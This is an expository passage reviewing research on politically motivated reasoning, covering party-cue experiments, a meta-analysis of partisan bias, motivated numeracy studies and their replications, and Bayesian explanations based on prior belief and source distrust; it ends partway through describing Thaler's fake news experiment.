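Some experiments tell people which party supports a policy or claim, information that political scientists call a party cue. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen gave 48 liberal and 31 conservative students an invented newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. In one version, the program paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years and added food stamps, housing subsidies, day care and college tuition. In the other, it paid $250 a month for at most a year and a half, with partial medical insurance and little else. No real program at the time was as generous as the first or as stringent as the second. The report also stated either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the proposal, or the reverse.

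The students then rated their support from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor). Their average ratings were as follows.

| Proposal | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favor | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent, Democrats in favor | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favor | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent, Republicans in favor | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals much preferred a harsh program backed by Democrats to a lavish one backed by Republicans, while conservatives much preferred the lavish one. Both groups said the details of the proposal had influenced them far more than the views of a typical Democrat or Republican.

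The students could judge the details. In a second experiment, liberals given no party cue rated the generous program 4.75 and the stringent one 3.31. Liberals rated the stringent program 5.00 when they read that Democrats supported it, and the generous program 3.20 when they read that Republicans supported it. Liberals who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare responded the same way as those who did not.

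Cohen also tested whether a party cue makes people stop reading, by showing 31 conservatives both programs side by side. Those who received party cues reported reading as closely as those who did not, and they remembered about as many details. Yet they preferred the generous program when Republicans supported it, while those without cues preferred the stringent one. Showing the programs together also ruled out the possibility that students had misjudged how generous a program was because they had nothing to compare it with.

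In the last experiment, 49 liberals read about a job-training program for people on welfare and wrote editorials that they believed would inform policymakers. When the report did not mention the parties, 76% wrote in favor of the program. When it stated that Democrats opposed the program, 71% wrote against it. Although everyone had read about the same jobs, the second group was more likely to mention menial work or low pay and less likely to mention good wages or useful training.

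This last result looks like motivated reasoning, since the students seem to have found facts to suit their party's position, but they could also have been taking advice. A liberal who learns that Democrats oppose a job program for the poor has some reason to suspect that the jobs are bad. Legislators know more about welfare than most students do, and it is sensible to defer to better-informed people who share one's values. The students denied that their party had influenced them, but this doesn't settle the question, because people can be unaware of taking advice or of defending a group.

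People may follow a party cue because they take it as advice or because they are loyal to the party. An experiment can partly separate the two by keeping the cue the same and varying how much people have their loyalty in mind. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014) did this with a summary of a 2007 US energy law. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He et al., 2026), which repeated the experiment on language models, describes the original design. Participants learned where party leaders stood and rated their support for the law from 1 to 7. The researchers told some participants that they would later have to justify their party affiliation and others that they would have to justify their opinion of the law. A third group got no such warning. People who expected to justify their affiliation agreed with their party more than the third group did, while people who expected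 to justify their opinion did not differ from the third group.

The extra agreement can't be explained only by people treating their party's position as advice, because thinking about one's affiliation does not make the party's leaders any better informed. But the warning may have made people pay more attention to the party cue. It may also have led some of them to give an answer they could easily square with their party membership later, whatever they thought of the law. The other warning had no effect, which is harder to interpret. People with no warning may already have been trying to be accurate, or having to justify an opinion about an energy law may not have worried people much.

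Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) had participants read arguments about drilling for oil or about the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had come to the United States as children. The researchers varied the strength of the arguments and whether participants learned that the parties were polarized on the issue. According to Pate and colleagues' summary, participants moved toward their party's position, and rated the arguments for it as stronger, only when they had learned that the parties were polarized. The experiment had 26 conditions, and the smallest had only 44 people.

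This fits the idea that people defend their group on issues that divide it from the out-group. But polarization also makes a party cue more informative. If almost all Democrats support a bill and almost all Republicans oppose it, a voter who usually agrees with one party can be fairly confident about which side they would take after studying the bill. That could explain why support for the policies shifted, but it explains the ratings of the arguments less well, since a party's support doesn't make an argument stronger. Still, someone who has decided to support drilling may call the arguments for it strong without reconsidering them.

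### Pooled results

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 US experiments, with 18,815 participants in total. In each, liberals and conservatives judged nearly identical information that either suited their political side or went against it. Some experiments varied the content, as Lord and his coauthors did, and others varied the source, as Cohen did. The team left out experiments that recorded only a general attitude afterwards, because people who start with different attitudes can reasonably end up with different ones.

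They expressed each result as a correlation, r. A value of 0 means people judged concordant and discordant information alike on average, and 1 would be the largest possible bias. The average was 0.245, so the political slant of the information accounted for about 6% of the variation in people's judgments. The table gives the results for four of the experiments described above.

| Experiment | Participants | All | Liberals | Conservatives |
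|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, welfare policy | 79 | 0.696 | 0.692 | 0.702 |
| Lord and colleagues, death penalty | 48 | 0.643 | 0.518 | 0.740 |
| Kahan and colleagues, protest film | 200 | 0.366 | 0.353 | 0.380 |
| Bolsen, Druckman and Cook, energy law | 153 | 0.361 | 0.326 | 0.400 |
| All 51 experiments | 18,815 | 0.245 | 0.235 | 0.255 |

The experiments by Cohen and by Lord and his coauthors produced the two largest effects of the 51. Both experiments had few participants and selected students with strong views. Three larger experiments on welfare policy, with between 509 and 895 participants each, are probably a fairer guide to ordinary Americans, and their effects were all between 0.20 and 0.24. Anyone who knows only the two famous experiments will therefore expect much more bias than researchers usually find.

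The average effect may be too high. The nine unpublished experiments had an average effect of 0.139, about half that of the published ones, as one would expect if striking results are easier to publish. However, another standard check, which looks for missing small experiments with weak results, found no sign of this problem. The effect also varied widely. Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new experiment could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.49, depending on features of the experiments that they could not identify.

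The analysis covers only the United States because the team wanted to compare liberals with conservatives, and those labels mean different things in different countries. The team had no reason to think that political bias is unique to Americans.

### Are liberals and conservatives equally biased?

That comparison was the main purpose of the analysis. Ditto and colleagues had asked 951 visitors to a website how biased the average Democrat and the average Republican were, and supporters of each party thought the other side was substantially more biased. Psychologists also had reason to suspect that conservatives were more biased, because many studies link conservatism to a need for order and certainty, which might make people more resistant to unwelcome information.

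In the pooled experiments, liberals and conservatives were almost equally biased. Conservatives showed more bias by an average of 0.009, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap was larger in some individual experiments. In one on health care, with 1,633 participants, the effect was 0.449 for conservatives and 0.106 for liberals. In one on abortion, with only 110 participants, liberals showed a clear bias and conservatives showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. The pooled result therefore does not imply that the two sides are equally biased on any given subject.

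Baron and Jost, in *False Equivalence* (2019), reject the conclusion that liberals and conservatives are equally biased. They argue first that these researchers were not trying to compare the two groups, and that their choices of issues and materials tended to keep differences from appearing. A researcher who only wants to demonstrate partisan bias will probably pick an issue that provokes both sides. A collection of such experiments might then show equal bias even if conservatives are more biased about politics as a whole.

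Ditto replies in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019) that most social psychologists are liberals, who might just as easily have picked subjects that make conservatives look bad. Both suggestions are guesses. Ditto rightly adds that provoking two groups equally doesn't guarantee that they will be equally biased, since one might still judge a policy on its content while the other follows its party. But Ditto also says that nobody could list all political issues and take a representative sample, which makes it hard to claim that the average of these 51 experiments describes liberals and conservatives in general.

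Baron and Jost also deny that the experiments measured an irrational bias, because it can be reasonable to judge new information by what one already believes. Ditto answers with Kahan's argument that people who let their prior beliefs decide how good the evidence is may never learn of a mistake. The reply also reports a survey in which 401 Americans each read about one of four kinds of experimental result. For every kind, more than 90% of those who read about it considered it a sign of bias. This shows that the team was using "bias" in its ordinary sense, but not that the behavior is irrational, since most people have never thought about likelihood ratios.

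Ditto concedes that the results of experiments with party cues may have a rational explanation when the policy is unfamiliar. However, the overall result does not depend on those experiments. The average effect was 0.236 in the 24 experiments that varied content and 0.251 in the 27 that varied the source, and neither set showed a significant difference between liberals and conservatives.

The reply then gives three examples that are hard to explain as rational. The first is the protest film. In the second, people judged the same dirty campaign trick more harshly when the other party used it. In the third, people counted an unclear mark on a ballot as a vote if it favored their own candidate but not the opponent. Ditto argues that a vague belief that one's own side has better people can't justify such specific judgments. That seems right about the campaign trick, where everyone knew what the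 politician had done. It is less convincing about the film, where viewers had to work out what was happening and may have had specific beliefs about how such protests usually go. The ballot example is weaker than it sounds, because the effect in that experiment, which had 100 participants, was only 0.041 in the pooled analysis and was not statistically significant.

The last disagreement is about accuracy. Baron and Jost argue that it makes no sense to talk about bias without a standard of accuracy, and that the habits of mind that lead to true beliefs are more common among American liberals. Ditto, who does not try to show that liberals and conservatives are equally accurate, argues that accuracy would reveal little about how people reason. One side could hold more true beliefs because it weighs evidence more fairly, seeks out a wider range of evidence, or just relies on more accurate news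 outlets.

Evidence from other countries complicates the broader claim about conservatives. Ditto notes that people with a strong need for security and certainty tend to be on the right in Western countries but on the left in formerly Communist ones. People with this need may become attached to whatever political order they grew up with. If so, a difference between left and right in one country would be weak evidence about left-wing or right-wing ideas as such.

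## Whether skilled reasoners are more biased

A 2012 study by Kahan, Ellen Peters and others found that the Americans who understood science best disagreed most about the risks of climate change. They would have disagreed least if people disagreed about scientific facts only because they didn't understand science. Kahan and colleagues later summarized this and similar surveys as showing that the people who understood science best were the most politically divided over climate change and nuclear power. The 2012 study looked at knowledge of science and at numeracy, which is the ability and disposition to use quantitative information. Psychologists measure numeracy with word problems, such as how many times a fair die would come up even in 1,000 rolls.

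A survey can't show why more skilled reasoners are more politically divided. People who are good with numbers may follow politics more closely and know better which opinions their side holds, or they may have read different evidence. In their gun-control experiment, Kahan, Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic therefore gave people the same table of data to interpret.

### Two explanations for disagreement about facts

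The four researchers wanted to test two competing explanations for why the public is divided over subjects like nuclear waste. According to the science comprehension thesis, the cause is that most people know little science and judge risks by quick intuition. Psychologists often call this intuition System 1 and slower, deliberate reasoning System 2. People who rely on System 1 overestimate vivid dangers and tend to notice whatever confirms their moral outlook.

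According to the identity-protective cognition thesis, people are able to understand the evidence, but group loyalty interferes. Numerate people have as much reason as anyone to agree with their friends, and they can also find support for the group's position in data that others can't follow.

Both explanations imply that numerate people will do better on a problem with no political content, but they differ about political problems. If poor comprehension explains the gap between the parties, numerate people should read the data correctly whichever side it favors, and the gap should shrink as numeracy rises. If loyalty explains it, the gap should grow, because numerate people would use their skill selectively to defend their group's position. This second hypothesis is called motivated numeracy.

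People who blame disputes about risk on poor comprehension usually recommend better science education, or leaving the decisions to experts who are insulated from politics. Kahan and colleagues value education for other reasons but don't expect it to end these disputes.

### The table task

Participants read that medical researchers had developed a new cream for skin rashes. Because rashes often get better or worse on their own, the researchers had given the cream to some patients and not others, and counted the results after two weeks. One version of the table looked like this.

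| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) reused these numbers in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* and calculated the rates. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 223 (74.8%) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 who didn't (83.6%), so the cream seems to have done harm.

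Most people take one of two shortcuts, and both give the wrong answer here. The first is to compare the two numbers in the top row. About three times as many cream users got better as got worse, so the cream appears to work, but among people without the cream, about five times as many got better as got worse. The second is to compare the two numbers in the left column. More than twice as many people got better with the cream as without it, but the group with the cream was also more than twice as large.

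Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that 223 cream users got worse and 75 got better. In that version, 25% of cream users improved, compared with 16% of the others. The cream worked, although both shortcuts suggest it did harm.

The political version concerned a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. The rows showed cities with and without a ban, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen over the following year. The correct answer in one variant was that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime rise, which suits conservatives, and in the other that they were more likely to see it fall, which suits liberals. Because the shortcuts always lead to the wrong answer, the data would at first glance seem to support the opposite side.

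### The original results

The researchers recruited 1,111 US adults in the spring of 2013 and randomly assigned each to one of the four tables. They combined party and ideology into a single scale from liberal Democrat to conservative Republican. Participants answered an average of 3.7 of the nine numeracy questions correctly. When asked about their table, 59% chose the wrong answer, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

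On the skin-cream tables, political outlook made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Numeracy helped, but mainly among the most numerate participants. Only 48% of the more numerate half of the sample answered correctly, compared with 75% of the top tenth. On the gun-control tables, only 57% of the top tenth answered correctly.

To see where more numerate people went wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to compare people who answered seven numeracy questions correctly with people who answered three. The table shows the more numerate group's advantage in percentage points, with 95% margins of error.

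| Political outlook | Correct answer | Advantage of high numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | Ban reduced crime (concordant) | 32 ± 20 |
| Conservative Republican | Ban increased crime (concordant) | 21 ± 16 |
| Liberal Democrat | Ban increased crime (discordant) | 11 ± 20 |
| Conservative Republican | Ban reduced crime (discordant) | 3 ± 16 |

Numeracy clearly helped people only when the correct answer suited their side, so the more numerate participants were more polarized. People whose side the data supported were more likely to answer correctly than people on the other side, by 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the more numerate.

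Kahan and colleagues think this happened because numerate people put in effort only when the easy answer was unwelcome. Suppose Dana is good with numbers, her party favors a higher minimum wage, and she sees a table of this kind about its effect on jobs. If the raw counts suggest that a higher wage protects jobs, she accepts them. If they suggest that it destroys jobs, she looks for a mistake, works out the percentages and finds that the data support her party. A less numerate friend would dislike the second table just as much but would not find the mistake. This also explains why the less numerate did worse than the numerate even when their party's answer was correct. If they had simply picked that answer without looking at the data, they would have done just as well.

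The evidence for this famous account is imprecise. The extra polarization among the numerate was estimated at 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so it could have been as little as 4. The estimates in the table are also uncertain, and numeracy may have helped liberals considerably even on the discordant version.

To the researchers' surprise, a participant of average politics and numeracy was also 26 points more likely to be right when the table showed that the ban had increased crime than when it showed that the ban had reduced it. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people, whatever their politics, expected a ban to be ineffective. If so, people's existing beliefs about gun laws affected how they read the table, and those beliefs could also explain some of the difference between the parties.

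### Does identity matter, and does skill make it worse?

The experiment supports two separate claims. The first is that people read a table more accurately when the correct answer suits their group. The second is that numerical skill increases this effect, and only this is what the report calls motivated numeracy. The first claim could be true without the second, in which case numerate partisans would be biased, but no more than anyone else.

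Researchers don't always distinguish the claim that skill makes bias worse from other claims about motivated numeracy. Connor and colleagues report reproducing "the motivated numeracy effect", but add that they found no sign of greater polarization among numerate people. They count four earlier replications as successful, including one by Kahan and Peters themselves with 1,596 participants and one about climate change in Australia. Counts of successful and failed replications can therefore be misleading about whether skill makes bias worse.

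Connor and colleagues recruited 746 people online, mostly in Britain, and replaced gun control with a stricter immigration policy that was supposed to reduce radicalization. They measured cultural worldviews instead of party affiliation. Egalitarian and communitarian participants usually did better on the table than others, but they did relatively worse when the correct answer was that the stricter policy had worked. Identity therefore affected accuracy outside the United States and on a new subject, but the effect was no larger among more numerate participants.

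But this was a weak test of the second claim. The researchers had planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money. Their seven numeracy questions were also rather easy, with an average score of 5.4, which makes it hard to tell very skilled people from moderately skilled ones. All participants had also spent ten minutes researching the general subject online before seeing the table, which might have changed how they approached it.

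*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, was much larger. Preregistering a study means publishing its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis later. According to a summary in Yu and Opfer's *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024), the replication had 3,000 participants and did not find that numeracy generally increased the effect of ideology.

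### An experiment on COVID-19

At least one study has also failed to support the first claim. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment from October 2020 in which 1,500 Americans were given tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccine side effects or hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had endorsed as a treatment. The researchers predicted that Democrats and Republicans would each do better when the data favored their own side. Instead, the two groups performed almost identically on every table, and numeracy did not change this.

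Yet participants did not read the tables objectively. Some saw data on whether a dry cough was more common with COVID-19 than with seasonal flu, a question the researchers chose because it was not political. When the data showed that it was more common, 84% answered correctly, but when a table with the same numbers showed that it was less common, 91% answered incorrectly. People seem to have answered from what they had heard about the disease.

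Maguire and colleagues conclude that laziness and prior beliefs are more likely causes of the partisan divide over COVID-19 than motivated reasoning. The cough result is good evidence that prior beliefs can outweigh the numbers in a table. But the lack of a party difference may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers expected Democrats to welcome evidence of vaccine side effects because Kamala Harris had expressed doubts about a vaccine approved under Trump. That was a reasonable guess in October 2020, but such doubts were hardly a settled party position. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for the mask result, because the parties had clearly divided over masks by then.

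### A representative sample

Kahan and Peters had responded to the early failed replications by arguing that motivated numeracy would show up only in a large sample that represented the range of ordinary Americans. The failed replications, they said, had used small convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to recruit. At least one had only 55 participants. The objection has some merit, since people who sign up for online studies can differ from the public in education, politics and practice at answering such questions.

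Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as the original study. Participants came from AmeriSpeak, a panel that draws households at random from a list covering the United States, and one of the original authors agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. The experiment kept the numbers from the original table but randomly assigned participants to one of five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Participants gave their position on the subject and answered nine numeracy questions before they saw the table.

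People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer matched their political identity. More numerate people were also more likely to be right. Both results fit the original experiment.

If motivated numeracy occurs, numeracy should improve accuracy more for concordant data than for discordant data, a difference called an interaction. Here the effect of numeracy on accuracy was 0.111 for concordant data and 0.110 for discordant data, and the estimated interaction was 0.002 (P = 0.94). The result was similar for liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans.

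On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was reversed, with less numerate people appearing more biased. People below the median in numeracy were 19 points more accurate with concordant data, while people above it were only 2 points more accurate. More numerate people appeared more biased only on taxation. Neither interaction was statistically significant. With fewer than 500 people per topic, the experiment provides little evidence about any single topic, so the combined result is more reliable.

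Stagnaro and colleagues also tested whether participants were defending their prior beliefs about the policy rather than their political side. After adjusting for prior beliefs, they found that accuracy was still 8.1 points higher when the correct answer fit participants' political identity. Agreement with prior beliefs added another 6.1 points. Neither effect was larger among more numerate participants. It is unclear how well such adjustments can separate belief from loyalty, in this study or others.

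This is the best single test of whether skill makes political bias worse, and it found no such effect. But the result doesn't fit the science comprehension thesis either, which Kahan and colleagues took to imply that the political gap would narrow among people who are good with numbers. Across the five topics, the gap stayed the same as numeracy rose. Numerate people made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes still tended to favor their own side.

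### Prior attitudes and number lines

Yu and Opfer thought party and ideology might be poor proxies for what people want to be true. They asked 1,000 American adults how likely a skin cream was to affect rashes, or gun control to affect crime, and then gave each person a table of data on the same topic. In their planned analysis, political outlook affected answers about gun control, but numeracy did not reliably strengthen that effect.

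Yu and Opfer found the pattern that Kahan and colleagues had described when they used prior attitude instead of political outlook. The more numerate people were, the more their accuracy depended on whether the data agreed with what they had said earlier. This was true even for the skin cream, where no party's position was at stake. Yu and Opfer suggest that numerate people may just be overconfident in their existing opinions.

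There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The analysis was unplanned, and Stagnaro and colleagues did not find the same interaction with prior beliefs when they looked for it. Some of the answers were also odd. Participants could have known nothing about an invented cream, yet 57% leaned toward the view that it would make rashes worse. On the version in which the cream worked, more numerate participants did worse than less numerate ones, the opposite of what the original experiment found. Careless answers could explain some of this, or the skin-cream question may not be as neutral as researchers have assumed.

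In this sample, political outlook correlated only 0.24 with opinions about gun control and crime, so the researchers could not expect it to predict well what a participant hoped to find. An experiment of this kind can fail to find an effect because people aren't biased, or because the researchers misjudged which result each participant wanted.

The experiment mainly tested a different way of presenting the data. Some participants saw each group of cities or patients as a horizontal bar on a number line, green for the share in which crime or rashes had decreased and red for the share in which they had increased. The two bars were the same length, so participants could compare proportions by eye without being misled by the sizes of the groups. Accuracy was 56% with number lines and 43% with tables. The improvement was about the same for political and nonpolitical data, and number lines did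 not reduce the influence of prior attitudes.

People who first saw a number line also did better on a table afterwards. 50% of them got it right, compared with 43% of those who started with a table. They might have learned to think in proportions, but they might also have benefited from having already tried the same problem once. The experiment had no group that saw two tables in a row, so it can't separate the two explanations.

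### Printing the percentages

Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tested a more direct way to help, which is to do the arithmetic for the reader. They ran two experiments with about 1,000 people each in the United Kingdom. The political table showed whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns that had made it easier to open Muslim prayer rooms. The researchers compared people who scored high and low on right-wing authoritarianism, a scale that covers conservatism, traditional values and attitudes to authority.

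On their first attempt in the second experiment, high scorers were right 64% of the time when extremism had increased and 31% of the time when it had decreased. Low scorers showed the opposite pattern, at 47% and 66%. The researchers then showed everyone the same table with percentages printed beside the counts. The gap among high scorers fell from 33 points to 2, while the gap among low scorers fell only from 19 points to 13. In the first experiment, the researchers had added a paragraph that explained the calculation and gave its results, but the bias shrank only slightly. Perhaps many participants did not read the explanation.

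Gustafsson and colleagues were responding to an earlier American experiment that tried to simplify the task with easier numbers. Participants in that experiment got more answers right, but they still did better when the answer suited their politics, and this tendency was no stronger among numerate participants. But the experiment did not closely test what Kahan and colleagues had proposed, because the shortcuts usually led to the correct answer, so numerate people seldom had a misleading first impression to correct.

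In the British experiments, too, numeracy did not widen the ideological gap. Numerate people did lose more accuracy than others when the subject was political. In the first experiment, they were right 89% of the time about the skin cream and 68% of the time about prayer rooms, while the least numerate did poorly on both. But the numerate had more accuracy to lose, and a drop in accuracy does not by itself show that they favored their own side.

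The table compares the experiments on the two claims.

| Experiment | Participants | Political subject | Did identity or ideology affect accuracy? | Did numeracy enlarge the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 | Gun control | Yes | Yes |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 | Immigration | Yes | No |
| Maguire and colleagues | 1,500 | COVID-19 | No | No |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 | Five subjects | Yes | No |
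| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 | Gun control | Yes | Only with prior attitude |
| Gustafsson and colleagues | 974 and 1,004 | Muslim prayer rooms | Yes | No |

The second claim could still hold for some topics. Yu and Opfer cite Swedish research in which numerate people were less biased than others about refugees and crime but more biased about gender quotas and company profits. However, results would also vary in both directions if the true effect were close to zero, so an exception would be convincing only if a second experiment on the same topic found it again.

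### Is the proposed mechanism motivated reasoning?

The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) argue in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* that even if Kahan and colleagues had been right about numerate people, their result would not have been good evidence for identity-protective cognition.

Kahan and colleagues' case against the science comprehension thesis relied heavily on numeracy. A difference between the parties on the gun-control table does not by itself count against the thesis, because people who can't interpret the table may fall back on what they already believe about guns, and those beliefs differ by party. Kahan and colleagues needed the extra polarization among numerate people because poor comprehension could not easily explain it.

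Glüer-Pagin and Spectre then examine the proposed explanation for that extra polarization. Kahan defines motivated reasoning as adjusting the weight of evidence to suit one's group, but under this explanation, the numerate partisans in the experiment did not do that. When their first impression was unwelcome, they calculated the rates and reached the correct answer. When it was welcome, they stopped early and made the same mistake as most other people. They never worked out that the rates were 75% and 84% and then dismissed the difference. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre conclude that although the mechanism involves a good deal of motivation to reason, it does not involve motivated reasoning.

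The objection works against Kahan's definition but less well against Kunda's broader account, in which a directional goal can bias the search for reasons. Someone who checks only unwelcome answers is searching in a biased way, even if they do each check honestly. For example, an auditor who examined only the expense claims of people she disliked could get all the arithmetic right and still produce a biased list of offenders.

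Whichever definition one prefers, the remedy depends on whether people stop reading too early or understand the evidence and discount it. Printing the percentages should help people who stop too early, because it makes the correct answer easy to see, but it should do little for people who see the answer and refuse to accept it. The prayer-room experiment somewhat supports the first description, at least for the high scorers, whose gap almost disappeared. But everyone in that experiment was looking at the table for a second time, and no group saw it twice without the percentages. The researchers also didn't observe how participants reached their answers. A better test would time participants or track their eyes. If the original account is right, numerate people should spend longer on the table, and look at all four numbers more often, when the first impression is bad news for their side.

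## Telling identity apart from prior belief, distrust and mere show

Dana gives little weight to the survey in which low-paid workers reported losing hours. She may be protecting her party's position, but there are at least three other explanations. She may have had good reasons to doubt the result before she read it. She may distrust the economist who reported it. Or she may be giving an answer she doesn't believe in order to show loyalty, which is called expressive responding.

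These explanations predict different behavior in other circumstances.

| If Dana's answer comes from | Then she should |
|---|---|
| Prior belief | Be just as doubtful of an equally surprising result that no party cares about |
| Distrust | Accept the same result from a source she trusts |
| Expressive responding | Answer differently when she has something to gain from being accurate |
| Identity-protective cognition | Read the evidence differently when its meaning for her party changes, even if her beliefs, her trust and her reasons to be honest stay the same |

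People in the same party tend to share beliefs and trust the same sources, so researchers have had trouble testing these predictions separately.

### Prior belief

Readers can give a study the same weight and still disagree, as Kahan's example of Daphne and Rita showed. Suppose Dana thought it 80% likely that the minimum-wage increase cost no jobs, and Carl thought it 20% likely. If both assign a likelihood ratio of 3 to a study supporting that claim, Dana's probability rises to 92% and Carl's to 43%.

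Many experiments try to avoid this problem by asking people how good the evidence is, not what they conclude from it. But prior beliefs can reasonably affect that judgment too. For example, someone whose bathroom scale shows that they lost ten kilos overnight has good reason to doubt the scale.

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that the field's two standard designs cannot show political motivation without a further assumption. Lord, Ross and Lepper kept a study's methods the same and switched its conclusion, while Cohen kept a policy the same and switched the party that supported it. Random assignment shows that the version people received caused the difference in their answers. To attribute that difference to a political motive, researchers also have to assume that the version affected people's reasoning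 in no other way.

Tappin and colleagues argue that this assumption, known as excludability, often fails. Switching a study's conclusion changes how welcome the study is to a reader, but also how plausible it is given what the reader already believes. Similarly, switching the party associated with a policy changes whose side the policy is on, but also what a reader can infer about it.

*Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) discusses a 2013 experiment by Kahan. Participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers, and then rated how valid it was as a test of open-minded thinking. Before they rated it, Kahan told some of them that people who accept climate change tend to score higher, and told others that climate skeptics do. People on the left rated the test as more valid if they had read that believers scored higher, and people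 on the right if they had read that skeptics did. This pattern was strongest among the participants with the highest scores.

A liberal who has read for years that the evidence for climate change is overwhelming has a reason to doubt a test of good thinking on which climate skeptics do well, so doubt that looks like loyalty may reflect prior belief. A chess player would likewise doubt a test of chess skill on which beginners outscored grandmasters, even with no affection for grandmasters as a group.

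This objection shows that the experiments can't separate the motive from ordinary belief, but the motive may still be present. Researchers can ask about prior beliefs and adjust for them, and the effect of identity remained after that adjustment in the five-topic experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues. But a question about gun control captures only some of what a person believes about guns, cities, crime statistics and the people who compile them.

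Tappin and colleagues used a different design that let them calculate what each person ought to believe. They showed 501 Americans 16 political statements, eight flattering to each party, and asked how likely each was to be true. After each answer, the participant saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was right two times out of three. This gives the signal a likelihood ratio of 2, so someone who thought a statement was 40% likely and then saw TRUE should end up at 57%. A politically biased person would move too far after welcome signals or not far enough after unwelcome ones.

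In this study and a follow-up, people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test ended up closer to the correct figure and showed little sign of being more politically biased than others. This is further evidence against the idea that skill makes bias worse. It is less informative about how people read an actual study, because readers can look for flaws in a study but not in the word TRUE.

Measuring beliefs instead of ratings can change a study's conclusion. In an experiment Kunda published in 1987, women who drank a lot of coffee read about research linking coffee to a disease in women. They rated the research as less convincing than other participants did, but they still raised their estimates of their own risk substantially. Anyone who saw only the ratings would have concluded that these women ignored the warning.

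### Distrust of the source

Two people with the same prior belief can also draw different conclusions from the same report because they trust its source to different degrees, even if neither cares which answer is right. Suppose a source reports that the wage increase cost no jobs. An honest source would report this 75% of the time if it is true and 25% of the time if it is false, while a dishonest source would always report it. Dana is 90% sure that the source is honest. For her, the chance of hearing this report is 77.5% if the claim is true and 32.5% if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. Carl is only 20% sure, so for him the chances are 95% and 85%, a ratio of about 1.1. If both began at even odds, Dana should now think the claim 70% likely and Carl 53%.

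In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) apply this point to the dispute over climate change in the United States. They argue that almost all the evidence for a popular explanation, that Republicans reject climate science because it contradicts what they want to believe, fits equally well with people who want the truth but disagree about whom to believe. They call this the observational equivalence problem.

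Bolsen and Druckman told people that scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The message increased belief in human-caused climate change among Democrats and among less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. They may have been defending their party's position. But they may also have trusted climate scientists less to begin with, in which case they would have discounted the message whatever they hoped was true.

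Even people who move away from a message may be trying to be accurate. Zhou showed Republicans one of eight messages from a former congressman calling for more government action on climate change. None of the messages increased support for action, and three reduced it. This may be a defensive reaction, but someone who thinks a speaker is well informed and has opposing goals can also sensibly do the reverse of what the speaker advises.

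Druckman and McGrath think there is little clear evidence on whether motivated reasoning about the climate is common or rare. They also warn against assuming that people who want the truth will agree with scientists. On unusually warm days, people of all political views become more likely to believe in climate change, although one warm day is poor evidence for it. A video promoting a climate conspiracy theory persuaded liberals and conservatives alike.

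Researchers could try to separate distrust from identity by having a trusted source deliver the unwelcome conclusion. If Carl only distrusts the economist, he should accept the same jobs result from someone he respects. But the people Carl respects are often on his own side, and once they accept the result, he can accept it without setting himself apart from his group. Changing the messenger therefore often removes both possible causes of his resistance at once.

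The distrust may itself be motivated. Carl might have decided that the economist was dishonest because he disliked the result. Yet an unbiased person also becomes more suspicious of a source that reports something surprising. Suppose Dana and Carl had both been 90% sure that the source was honest, but Dana had thought the claim 80% likely and Carl 20%. By Bayes' rule, Dana should then lower her trust to 85% and Carl should lower his to 76%. Carl has more reason to suspect dishonesty because, given his beliefs, he would expect an honest source to report job losses. To detect motivated distrust, a researcher needs a case in which prior beliefs give a person no reason to trust one message more than its opposite.

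### Thaler's test of motivated trust

The economist Michael Thaler found a way to construct such a case for almost any question with a numerical answer. In the experiment that Thaler (2020) reports in *The Fake News Effect*, one question stated that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, and asked for the rate in 2016. Each question had three steps:

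1. The participant gives a median estimate, meaning a number that they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below.
2. A computer picks one of two sources at random. One, called True News, always tells the truth, and the other, called Fake News, never does. The participant sees a message that the answer is greater than their estimate, or that it is less, but does not learn which source sent it.
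3. The participant judges how likely it is that the message came from True News.

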